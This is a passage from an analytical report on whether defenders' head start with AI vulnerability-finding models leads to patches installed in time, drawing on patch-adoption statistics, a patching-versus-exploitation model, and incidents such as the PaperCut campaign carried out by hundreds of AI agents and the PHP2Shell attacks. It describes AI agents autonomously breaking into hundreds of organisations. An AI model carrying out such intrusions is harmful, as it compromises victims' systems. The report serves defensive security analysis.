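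The OSS Scanner service removes Anthropic's queue, but maintainers must now check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive too many reports. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can keep up with the serious reports, so it may help the best-staffed projects most.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them may make a fix more likely. KIberblick's small AI search programme reported 120 findings, each with evidence that a maintainer could reproduce, to 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. KIberblick sent each project eight reports on average, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not by itself explain Anthropic's lower fix rate. But KIberblick is describing its own work, and its projects may have had more time or easier bugs.

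### Owners who repair their own code

A company that searches its own software avoids much of this. It doesn't need an outside firm to write reports or an agreement on how many to send, and it can assign paid engineers to the repairs. Anthropic's roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

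The Cloudflare figure counts discoveries, not repairs. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, provides better evidence on repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because Anthropic gave neither the severity of the 2,100 flaws nor the number that customers found but didn't fix.

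Those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, not Mythos Preview. So companies did not need a restricted model to make a large number of repairs, and might have made many of the same ones without a head start.

### AI-written patches

Claude Security also suggests that AI can speed up repair when the person who receives the patch has the authority to install it. Anthropic says that by June many of its partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. OpenAI has automated more of the process for Linux. In November, its *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated a patch for each. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

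OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to patch these flaws. But the 948 are machine-generated patches, whereas Anthropic's 629 are fixes that maintainers released, so the two numbers measure different steps. Anthropic includes a proposed patch in its reports when its tools produce one, yet most of the flaws it has reported remain unpatched. Writing the patch is evidently only part of the delay, because someone who understands the program still has to decide whether the change is safe.

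Fixing a serious flaw can take a lot of coordination. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects, as part of its Daybreak security initiative (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one using an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the public announcement.

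Google has the advantage of owning much of the code it repairs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini models to automate finding flaws, sorting them and writing patches. In July the company began offering its patch-writing agent, CodeMender, as a managed service. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent tests whether a flaw is exploitable by building an exploit and running it in an isolated environment. Like the exploits that Arapov found useful, such tests could save reviewers some work.

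Anthropic has also put money into easing the open-source shortage. By August it had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and announced $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI use and not directly for volunteers' time, so they will relieve the shortage only as far as AI can take over the checking and repair.

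### Coverage when the lead ended

In early September, two weeks after GLM-5.3 became downloadable, about 18 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had patches. The earlier illustration of coverage assumed that maintainers would fix 80 percent of the flaws found. Replacing that with 18 percent, and keeping the other two assumptions, lowers the share of flaws fixed on an average machine from about half to about 12 percent (0.8 × 0.18 × 0.8 ≈ 0.12). Even 12 percent is an overestimate, because it leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

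The most dangerous flaws were probably fixed at a higher rate than this average. As of May, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, but only 2 percent of the others. If they kept prioritizing severe flaws, the repairs removed a larger share of the risk than of the flaws. Anthropic's partners may also have fixed a much higher share of the flaws in their own software, but without a total for their repairs, nobody outside the programme can estimate that share.

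Defenders of open-source software found many flaws during their head start but didn't have time to fix most of them. In early September, about 1,900 reported flaws had no known patch. By November that number had risen to about 4,460, including some false alarms.

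## How fast do finished patches reach the machines that need them?

In a large set of business data from 2025, about a third of affected machines still had no fix four weeks after the US government listed a flaw as one attackers were using. A fifth had none after three months, and 9 percent after a year. PCs generally got fixes within two weeks, largely through automatic updates, but some servers and network devices took four to eight months. To protect those slower machines, a patch has to come out months before the head start ends.

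### Flaws that attackers already use

The best data on patch adoption covers flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to this list once it knows attackers have used it. In February 2026 the list had just over 1,500 entries, about one in 200 of all vulnerabilities ever published. Federal civilian agencies have to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, which was seven days for a Cisco flaw that spies had exploited, according to the security company Tenable (2025). Many private organisations also use the list to decide what to patch first.

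The most detailed figures come from *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) by Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Qualys analysed about a billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one flaw on one machine. Qualys counts how many of these cases remain open at set times after CISA lists the flaw. This count includes cases that nobody fixes, which an average repair time would leave out.

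| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Each year in the table runs from November to October. The 2022 figures are less comparable because the list was new. The figures for later days may look slightly too good, since Qualys had less time to observe flaws that CISA added late in a year.

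Organisations improved until 2024, then slipped back to roughly their 2023 level. Qualys attributes this to the volume of cases, which rose by 78 percent in a year to 527 million. Among the cases that organisations closed, the median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that companies cannot close the gap by gradually adding staff and tools, and that they need automatic repair.

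Abbasi heads threat research at Qualys, which sells automatic repair. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. A median over completed repairs excludes machines that remain unrepaired, so it could hold steady even if their number grew. The flaws that CISA listed in 2025 may also have been harder to fix than those of 2024. A better argument for a limit on human speed is that in each of the four years, 58 to 64 percent of cases were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and government deadlines.

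### Why the published figures differ

Verizon, the telecommunications company, also reports on the CISA list every year, but its last three reports measure slightly different things. The *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* counted from the day a patch became available. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the listed flaws, and about 8 percent were still open after a year.

The share of listed flaws that organisations had fixed completely fell over the next two reports. It was 38 percent in the 2025 report, according to the security company GreyNoise (2025), and 26 percent in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses data up to autumn 2025. Verizon says the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43 days in a year. But GreyNoise gives 32 days as the 2025 report's figure for edge devices, such as firewalls, and 38 days for all listed flaws.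 If 38 days is the right comparison, the delay grew by five days instead of eleven.

Organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of flaws, while Qualys found that they had closed 91 percent of cases. The figures probably differ because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it on every affected machine. If each machine had a 91 percent chance of getting the patch, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines would fix all of them only 27 percent of the time (0.91^14 ≈ 0.27). Zafran's *Patches Take Weeks, Exploits Take Hours* (2026) reports that the share of flaws with no fix rose from 12 to 16 percent, which leaves 58 percent partly fixed.

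Verizon's measure is better for judging whether a particular company is safe, since an attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get in, while Qualys' is better for estimating how many machines are exposed across all companies. Both show a decline in 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the median organisation also had more listed flaws to patch that year, 16 compared with 11 a year earlier.

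Patches that result from a head start probably spread more slowly than these figures suggest. Verizon warned in 2024 that its sample consists of companies that can afford to hire a vulnerability-management firm, and that the overall situation is much worse. (The sample also leaves out home users, whose phones and browsers may update faster.) More importantly, attackers have used every flaw on the CISA list, which gives organisations a reason to hurry. The aim of a head start is to produce patches before any attack. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of Anthropic's flaws, so few companies will treat the rest as emergencies. Verizon says large companies usually aim to patch within 30 to 60 days, or perhaps 15 for critical flaws.

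Qualys measured how often organisations patch without that urgency. In 2025, they fixed 12 percent of cases before CISA had listed the flaw, down from 17 percent the year before. The share is low partly because organisations lacked the opportunity to patch sooner. Of 52 listed flaws for which Qualys knew when attacks began, attackers had exploited half before anyone disclosed them publicly.

### Automatic and manual updates

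The speed of patching depends heavily on the kind of machine. Among those 52 flaws, the median time to fix software on endpoints, such as office PCs and laptops, was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million cases. Qualys credits the automated patching available for these machines. On servers and network equipment, an administrator often has to test the update, get approval and find a time when the system can go offline.

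| Software with the flaw | Median days to fix |
|---|---|
| Endpoint software | Under 14 |
| Veeam, for backups | 116 |
| Oracle WebLogic, for running business applications | 125 |
| F5 network equipment | 231 |
| Cisco IOS XE, for routers and switches | 232 |

These examples come from a sample that favours well-known flaws, and some server software is patched faster. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common framework for building web applications, the median repair time was 49 days, but the average was 266 days because the slowest repairs took so long. A company can meet its target for the typical machine and still be exposed for most of a year because a few machines lag far behind.

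PCs can also be slow to get patches, because automatic update systems protect only the programs they cover. After a serious flaw was disclosed in WinRAR, a file-compression program, the average organisation took 137 days to fix it, and about 15 percent of vulnerable systems were still unpatched after a year.

Patches for PC software in general used to spread more slowly. A 2015 study by Nappa and co-authors examined patching in client software, the programs people run on their own computers. Drawing on that study, CSET estimated in 2022 that after 100 days only about half of machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. CSET noted that adoption had been getting faster, partly because of automatic updates. The 2015 study is not directly comparable with the Qualys data, which covers only flaws that attackers have used.

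Automatic updates also make it easier to handle many fixes at once. Mozilla put its 271 repairs into a single version of Firefox, so a browser that updates itself gets all of them in one step. The work of patching depends more on the number of separate updates than on the number of flaws. An administrator may have to test and install updates for dozens of server products. If AI finds many flaws across all those products, the administrator will have more updates to get through, even if each one takes no more work.

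### How much time is left for installation

A simple formula shows how the speed of installation and the length of the lead work together. Suppose that a share U of machines never gets the patch, and that the rest install it with a half-life of h days. This means that half of the machines still waiting install it in each period of h days. After t days, the exposed share is:

U + (1 − U) × 2^(−t/h)

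Suppose U is 10 percent and t is 120 days. If h is 30 days, four half-lives pass and about 16 percent of machines remain exposed. If h is 60 days, two half-lives pass and about 33 percent remain exposed. Faster patching cannot bring the share below 10 percent, because that 10 percent of machines never update.

The t in this formula is only the part of the head start that remains after defenders have found the flaw, fixed it and released the patch. Losing half of that time has the same effect as doubling the half-life, as this table shows for the same illustrative U:

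| Days left for installation | Exposed, half-life of 30 days | Exposed, half-life of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16% | 33% |
| 60 | 33% | 55% |
| 30 | 55% | 74% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.3's parameters were published 140 days after Mythos Preview was announced. If a defender found a flaw on day 20 and the maintainer took 90 days to release a patch, 30 days were left to install it. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, half of the machines would still have been exposed when anyone could download a comparable model.

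A head start of a few months can protect most machines that update automatically, but it does little for network equipment that is updated manually. Suppose the half-life is 14 days for endpoints and 232 days for Cisco's network software, in line with the medians above, and U is 10 percent for both. With 120 days left, 10 percent of the endpoints and 73 percent of the Cisco devices would still be exposed at the end. With 30 days left, 30 percent of the endpoints and 92 percent of the Cisco devices would be.

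Real adoption curves are less regular than the formula. For flaws that CISA listed in 2025, about 86 percent of cases were open at the time of listing. From that starting point, with U at 9 percent and a half-life of 18 days, the formula matches the 35 percent that Qualys found still open on day 28. But it predicts 11 percent for day 91, when Qualys found 20.6 percent. This is probably because the data mixes fast and slow machines. The fast ones update first, so the machines that remain take longer and longer. A half-life estimated from the first month will therefore overstate how much gets patched in the next two.

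Organisations have already had head starts like this and failed to use them. Attackers first exploited one WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, when a patch had been available for more than two months. The median fix took 125 days, so most machines were still vulnerable when the attacks began. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in UnRAR, a tool for unpacking compressed files, after 70 days, but organisations took an average of 178 days to fix it. That average may overstate the typical delay, since a few very late fixes can raise it a lot.

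The response to Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a very large number of programs use, was much faster. A researcher told the software's maintainers at Apache about the flaw on 24 November 2021, and they had a patch ready when they announced it on 9 December. Security teams then worked around the clock, and Verizon credits quick patching with keeping the damage small. Even so, CSET notes that vulnerable systems were still common on the internet four months later. Verizon does not expect the industry to repeat such an effort for every flaw, and thousands of new patches at once would make that even harder.

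These rates also affect the earlier estimate of coverage, which assumed that operators install each patch on 80 percent of machines. In Qualys' 2025 data, operators had patched 79 percent of machines after three months, but only 65 percent after four weeks and 32 percent after one week. If the typical open-source patch had been out for four weeks when the lead ended, the share of flaws fixed on an average machine would be about 9 percent, not 12 percent (0.8 × 0.18 × 0.65 ≈ 0.09). The difference is small because so few of the flaws had patches. If a company quickly repaired its own product, slow installation by customers would reduce protection far more.

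### Faster patch writing or faster installation?

AI can already write patches. Lohn and Jackson's 2022 technical paper for CSET, mentioned earlier, examines how much that helps if people install them no faster. It models the race between patching and exploitation by combining three delays, each based on earlier studies.

The first delay is writing the patch. About 78 percent of vulnerabilities have a patch by the time they become public, so the model covers only the other 22 percent. The share of these with a patch after t days is:

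1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

Under this formula, developers finish half of the patches within about 10 days but take months over some of the rest. The second delay is installation. Once a patch exists, the share of machines that have installed it after t days is:

1 − e^(−t/144)

This corresponds to a half-life of 100 days, which Lohn and Jackson took from the study by Nappa and co-authors. The third delay is the time that attackers need to write an exploit. The share of flaws with an exploit after t days is:

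0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

About half of flaws have an exploit by day 50. To find the share of systems that attackers can exploit, Lohn and Jackson add the two patching delays, work out the share of systems still unpatched on a given day, and multiply it by the share of flaws with an exploit. The result peaks at 41 percent on day 55, because exploits at first appear faster than people install patches. It then falls slowly, to 8.5 percent after a year.

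They then changed one delay at a time. If developers wrote every patch instantly, the peak would be about 13 percent lower, roughly half the reduction from fivefold faster installation. The difference is greater by day 100, when the equations in the full paper give about 37 percent of systems exposed at the original speeds, about 31 percent with instant patch writing, and about 10 percent with fivefold faster installation. CSET's summary for policymakers states that fivefold faster installation would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible because a number of computers cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The error probably arose because 37 percent is about four times 10 percent.

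Faster installation matters even more if AI writes exploits quickly. In the model, when exploits and patches both appear instantly, half of systems are still exposed on day 100 because they have not installed the patch. Fivefold faster installation would cut this to about 3 percent, but this result depends on every machine updating eventually. If 10 percent never did, about 13 percent would still be exposed on day 100, even with the faster installation.

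Lohn and Jackson present the model as a way to make assumptions explicit, not as a precise forecast. They treat the three delays as independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch. They also assume that attackers can use an exploit everywhere as soon as it exists. These simplifications probably do not change the main result, because the 100-day half-life for installing patches is much longer than the typical time to write one.

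The result depends on that difference. If installation were five times as fast, writing the patch would become the main delay, and eliminating that delay would cut exposure on day 100 from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. Software that updates itself is already close to this situation. The model also assumes that developers can keep up with new reports. They mostly did in the data behind the model, but open-source maintainers could not in 2026. Writing patches faster would therefore help most with open-source programs that update automatically, and installing them faster would help most with servers and network equipment.

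Patch installation is hard to speed up because administrators have good reason to fear a faulty patch. CSET suggests better ways of testing patches so that administrators can trust them sooner. Qualys recommends blocking dangerous traffic or isolating vulnerable machines while a patch waits for approval. These measures could help protect equipment that takes months to update, particularly because attackers can study a released patch to learn about the flaw it fixes.

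## Does releasing a patch help attackers?

Releasing a patch helps attackers as long as some machines haven't installed it. The patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals that older versions have a flaw. Defenders who use a head start to release thousands of patches therefore also give attackers thousands of hints. In 2026, attackers with AI agents acted on such hints within days or even minutes, though they also attacked some flaws before any patch existed.

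A small experiment from 2024 suggests that a public description of a flaw can make it much easier to exploit. Fang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 15 known flaws, as Madhavapeddy (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. The agent exploited 87 percent of them when it had the public descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. Newer models find many flaws unaided, so they may gain less from a description, but it still saves them from searching for the flaw.

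### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

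The average can be negative even if most attacks follow the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is −7 days. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, including those that defenders find first and everyone patches in time.

AI agents cannot explain most of the decline. Of the 70-day drop, 64 days had occurred by 2024, and in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant does not regard even 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

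The negative figures also don't show that patches help attackers, because anyone who attacks before a patch is released can't learn from it. The figures make early discovery look more valuable, because it could prevent these attacks. But a patch can bring in more attackers. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Some of the three might have joined in anyway once they heard about the first attacks.

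Attackers are also attacking more flaws. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

### PaperCut: four days' notice

PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. The largest known campaign to exploit these flaws came after the patches.

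GreyNoise reconstructed that campaign. On 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, started with an empty workspace and the public advisory, and broke into a real server just under four hours later. The next morning hundreds of AI agents began the main attack and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the servers were in education. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks without human intervention.

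PaperCut's customers had four days to install the patch before this attacker started attacking. Most machines go unpatched for longer than that, even when attackers are already using the flaw.

The agents used a model from DeepSeek, so the attacker did not need one like Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had been months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests. A public patch spares attackers the work of discovering the flaw, the part that most needs a very capable model. Defenders' head start on any one flaw may therefore end on the day they release the patch, even if attackers' models are still months behind.

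Breaking into a print server is much less serious than controlling the whole network. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. One of their routes to full control worked only where the victim had never installed patches from 2021, and in at least one case Cloudflare's firewall kept the attacker out. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps. The figure of 12 probably exaggerates how much it helps, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes.

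### PHP: attacks before the patch

Attacks on PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helped to repair, began even earlier, before the fix was released. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI described them as flaws that AI had found before attackers did. In August, an audit that OpenAI paid for showed that attackers could exploit the flaws, and the people who knew kept them private while PHP's maintainers prepared a fix. On 17 October, one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, received the first known attempt. The maintainers released the fix on 21 October, after details had leaked, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.

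Amazon does not know how the first attacker learned about the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently, as the security company Wiz had. It is also unknown whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

The announcement brought in far more attackers. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before it, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The patch and the publicity arrived together, so it is unclear from these counts how much of the surge the patch itself caused.

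Very few of the attempts succeeded at first. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from one address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October, but on a decoy set up to make them easy. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) explains that no public exploit yet worked reliably on a default PHP set-up. The security company Trail of Bits had built one that did, according to its chief executive, but kept it private.

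CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws, as Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network with ties to the US government. Because the flaws were hard to exploit, operators who patched within the first few days were probably in time, but PaperCut's customers had less time to patch.

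On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the attack path the October fix had closed.

### Do private disclosure periods still work?

Coordinated disclosure relies on keeping a flaw private until the fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued in August that AI has made this secrecy ineffective. Someone had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a flaw in an OCaml web library, and the trading firm Jane Street had passed on the report privately. Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that probed for the same kind of flaw.

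Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that open-source projects need a new process if attackers can move this fast. Schneier (2026) discussed the argument in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*.

The timing of the ten-minute episode could be a coincidence, because attackers routinely scan websites for this kind of flaw. The proposed fix was also public, so the episode is better evidence about repairing flaws in the open than about keeping them private. A second observation supports Madhavapeddy better. Before posting the fix, Madhavapeddy gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro only a general idea of the problem, and the model found several related flaws. An attacker might be able to do the same with a single leaked sentence.

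One way to reveal less to attackers is to write fixes in private, so that automated monitoring can't detect them until the release. Madhavapeddy proposed this, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog. Another is to combine many fixes into one update, as Mozilla did, but this delays finished fixes by an average of 15 days if a project releases once a month.

Releasing a fix without announcing it could backfire, because administrators rely on announcements to decide what is urgent, while attackers can inspect the new version anyway. Delays in assigning CVE numbers already cause a milder form of this problem. In a comment quoted by Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says it now takes three to four weeks to get a CVE number for a new flaw, up from two to three days. He releases fixes without waiting for the number, so companies whose scanners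 search by CVE number may overlook them for weeks.

Shorter disclosure periods, like those Anthropic will adopt in January 2027, leave less time for a leak or an independent discovery. But maintainers will have less time for each repair, just as reports are increasing. Craig-Wood's project received about 20 reports in its first ten years and then over 40 in one month.

Telling fewer people about a flaw might help as much as telling them later. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). But Cloudflare and others could prepare protections for PHP only because they knew about the flaws in advance.

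Amazon would rather speed up installation. It argues that companies should measure patch times in hours, because attackers now move too fast for targets of seven or 30 days. Administrators can rarely work that fast by hand, so in practice this means automatic or forced updates. Google sends small Chrome updates directly to users, but Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers cannot, because they do not control the machines their software runs on. A forced update would also spread a faulty patch as quickly as a working one.

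Some protections work before the patch arrives. A web application firewall examines incoming requests and blocks those that resemble a known attack. CrowdSec, which makes one, had a rule for the PHP flaws in place 3 hours and 47 minutes before the fix came out. The firewall blocked 17 addresses before the flaws appeared in the CVE catalogue. That was still four days after the first attempt on Amazon's honeypots. These firewalls protect only the servers behind them, and attackers may manage to disguise their requests, so operators still need the patch. Mandiant recommends patching quickly and strictly isolating web servers that face the internet.

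### Does fast exploitation cancel the gain from early discovery?

Releasing a patch does not help attackers if they would have found the flaw anyway. If attackers find the flaw first, a machine is exposed for the d days between the first attack and the patch's release, and for another i days until the operator installs it. If defenders find the flaw first, the patch is released before any attack. If attackers then need e days to exploit the flaw, the machine is exposed for i − e days, or not at all if the operator installs the patch within e days. Even if e is zero, the machine is exposed for d fewer days than if attackers had found the flaw first.

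Flaws that attackers would never have found are different, because the patch exposes slow machines to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If attackers had a probability q of finding the flaw themselves, releasing the patch early reduces expected exposure when:

q × (d + i) > i − e

The table shows how high q has to be for an early patch to reduce exposure. It uses Qualys' median installation times, rounded up to 14 days for PCs, and assumes for illustration that d is 30 days.

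| Machines | Days to install | Minimum q if exploits take 60 days | Minimum q if exploits are immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office PCs | 14 | 0% | 32% |
| Veeam backup servers | 116 | 38% | 79% |
| Cisco routers and switches | 232 | 66% | 89% |

Faster exploitation therefore mainly makes slow installation more dangerous. On PCs, an early patch still reduces exposure if attackers had even a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw anyway. On network equipment that takes most of a year to update, immediate exploitation can cancel this benefit unless attackers were very likely to find the flaw.

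The formula treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Days after the announcement are probably more dangerous than days before it, because many more attackers know about the flaw, and this raises the minimum q. But the release also lets each operator limit their exposure by installing the patch quickly, which even a careful operator could not do before.

Leaving a flaw unpatched to keep it secret is also becoming riskier, because q rises as capable models spread. In November, Amazon reported that AI agents used by China-linked hackers had discovered and exploited an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging program, without a patch to guide them (Kovacs 2026, *Amazon*).

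Another advantage of releasing a patch during a head start is that attackers have to use weaker models to act on the hint it gives. PaperCut suggests that this advantage is modest, since a DeepSeek model was good enough. Patches for most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects in 2026 will not have even this advantage, because they will come out when attackers can already download GLM-5.3.

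## What happens to systems that are never patched?

A system that nobody patches stays vulnerable for as long as it runs, unless its owner shields it in some other way. Patches produced during a head start don't protect it. In October and November 2026, attackers spoiled food in hundreds of European shops by taking over refrigeration controllers. In the attack in France, most of the controllers were too old to get security updates or were running outdated software.

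### Why some machines never get a patch

For many old products, no patch exists. Danfoss, the Danish company that made most of the controllers in the French shops, had stopped updating its older models years earlier. Heaton (2026) reports in *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?* that the company retired one of these models in 2016 and another in 2021. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while its maker may stop supporting the software much sooner.

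Other machines have a patch, but their operators cannot easily shut them down to install it. Hospitals also usually wait for a device's manufacturer to test a patch, because an untested one could make a scanner or a pump malfunction. US regulators seldom require a new review for a change that only improves security, so regulatory review probably explains less of the delay than people assume.

Sometimes the owner of a system does not know the flaw is there. Programmers build software from libraries, ready-made components that other people wrote, and those libraries contain other libraries. A company may therefore run a vulnerable component that it never chose and that is not on any list of its software.

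Small organisations may have nobody to do the patching. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists small businesses, volunteer software projects, and the old control systems of water and electricity utilities among the fragile parts of the system. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which hold sensitive data or run critical systems but chronically underinvest in security and compete with banks for scarce specialists.

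It can also be unclear which of two companies is responsible for updates. After the French attack, Danfoss pointed to old models and outdated software, but the owner of the supermarket chain Intermarché replied that Danfoss, rather than the shops, managed the systems. If each company expects the other to install updates, a machine can go unpatched even though both have the staff to do it.

Nobody has measured the whole long tail of unpatched systems, and the partial measurements vary widely. Qualys found 9 percent of cases still open after a year, but only among organisations that pay for software to find them. The FBI cited a survey in which 53 percent of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had a known critical vulnerability. In France, 74 percent of the Danfoss control panels exposed to the internet ran a version older than the one that fixed three known flaws. Danfoss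 had patched the last of those flaws about 14 months earlier. At that pace, it would take more than two and a half years for half of the panels to get the fix. These panels are probably less well patched than average, since careful owners would not have left them open to the internet.

### WannaCry: two months' warning

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw that it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a worm (a self-spreading program) that used this exploit. It encrypted the files on each computer and displayed a demand for about $300. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

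The UK's National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals and related health services, and infected almost 600 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

Defenders had the patch 31 days before attackers who depended on the published exploit could use it, and 59 days before the worm appeared. In March and again in April, the health service's technology agency told trusts to install it. Most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them. A small minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer generally supported and for which it released an emergency fix only after the attack began. Two months was enough time for Microsoft and for everyone whose computers updated automatically,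 but not for organisations that had to arrange each update.

The auditors also found that even without patching, trusts could have kept the worm out by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. The owners of machines that were still vulnerable in May 2017 had therefore not used either of the two simple protections available to them.

### Log4j: a flaw with thousands of hiding places

Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, remained unpatched on some systems for a different reason. Many security teams responded quickly but could not find every copy of Log4j. Google found in December 2021 that most of the affected Java packages included Log4j only through another package, often several layers down, and the maintainers of each layer had to update before the next could.

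In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. A decade is about 26 times as long as the Mythos Preview head start.

Later measurements fit that forecast. Tenable found in October 2022 that 2.5 percent of the machines it examined were vulnerable, down from 10 percent in December 2021, but that 72 percent of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. On 29 percent of the vulnerable machines, the flaw had returned after a complete repair, which can happen when someone installs a product containing an old copy of Log4j. Sonatype, which runs the main public repository for Java software, reported in late 2025 that about 13 percent of that year's Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions. Automated systems may download the same file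 many times, so this figure doesn't measure installations, but it does show that developers were still building software with the flaw four years after the fix.

The board also found that attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used it. The number of unpatched machines is therefore a poor guide to how much damage will follow. The damage also depends on how many attackers have the time and skill to look for those machines, and capable open models could increase that number.

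### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

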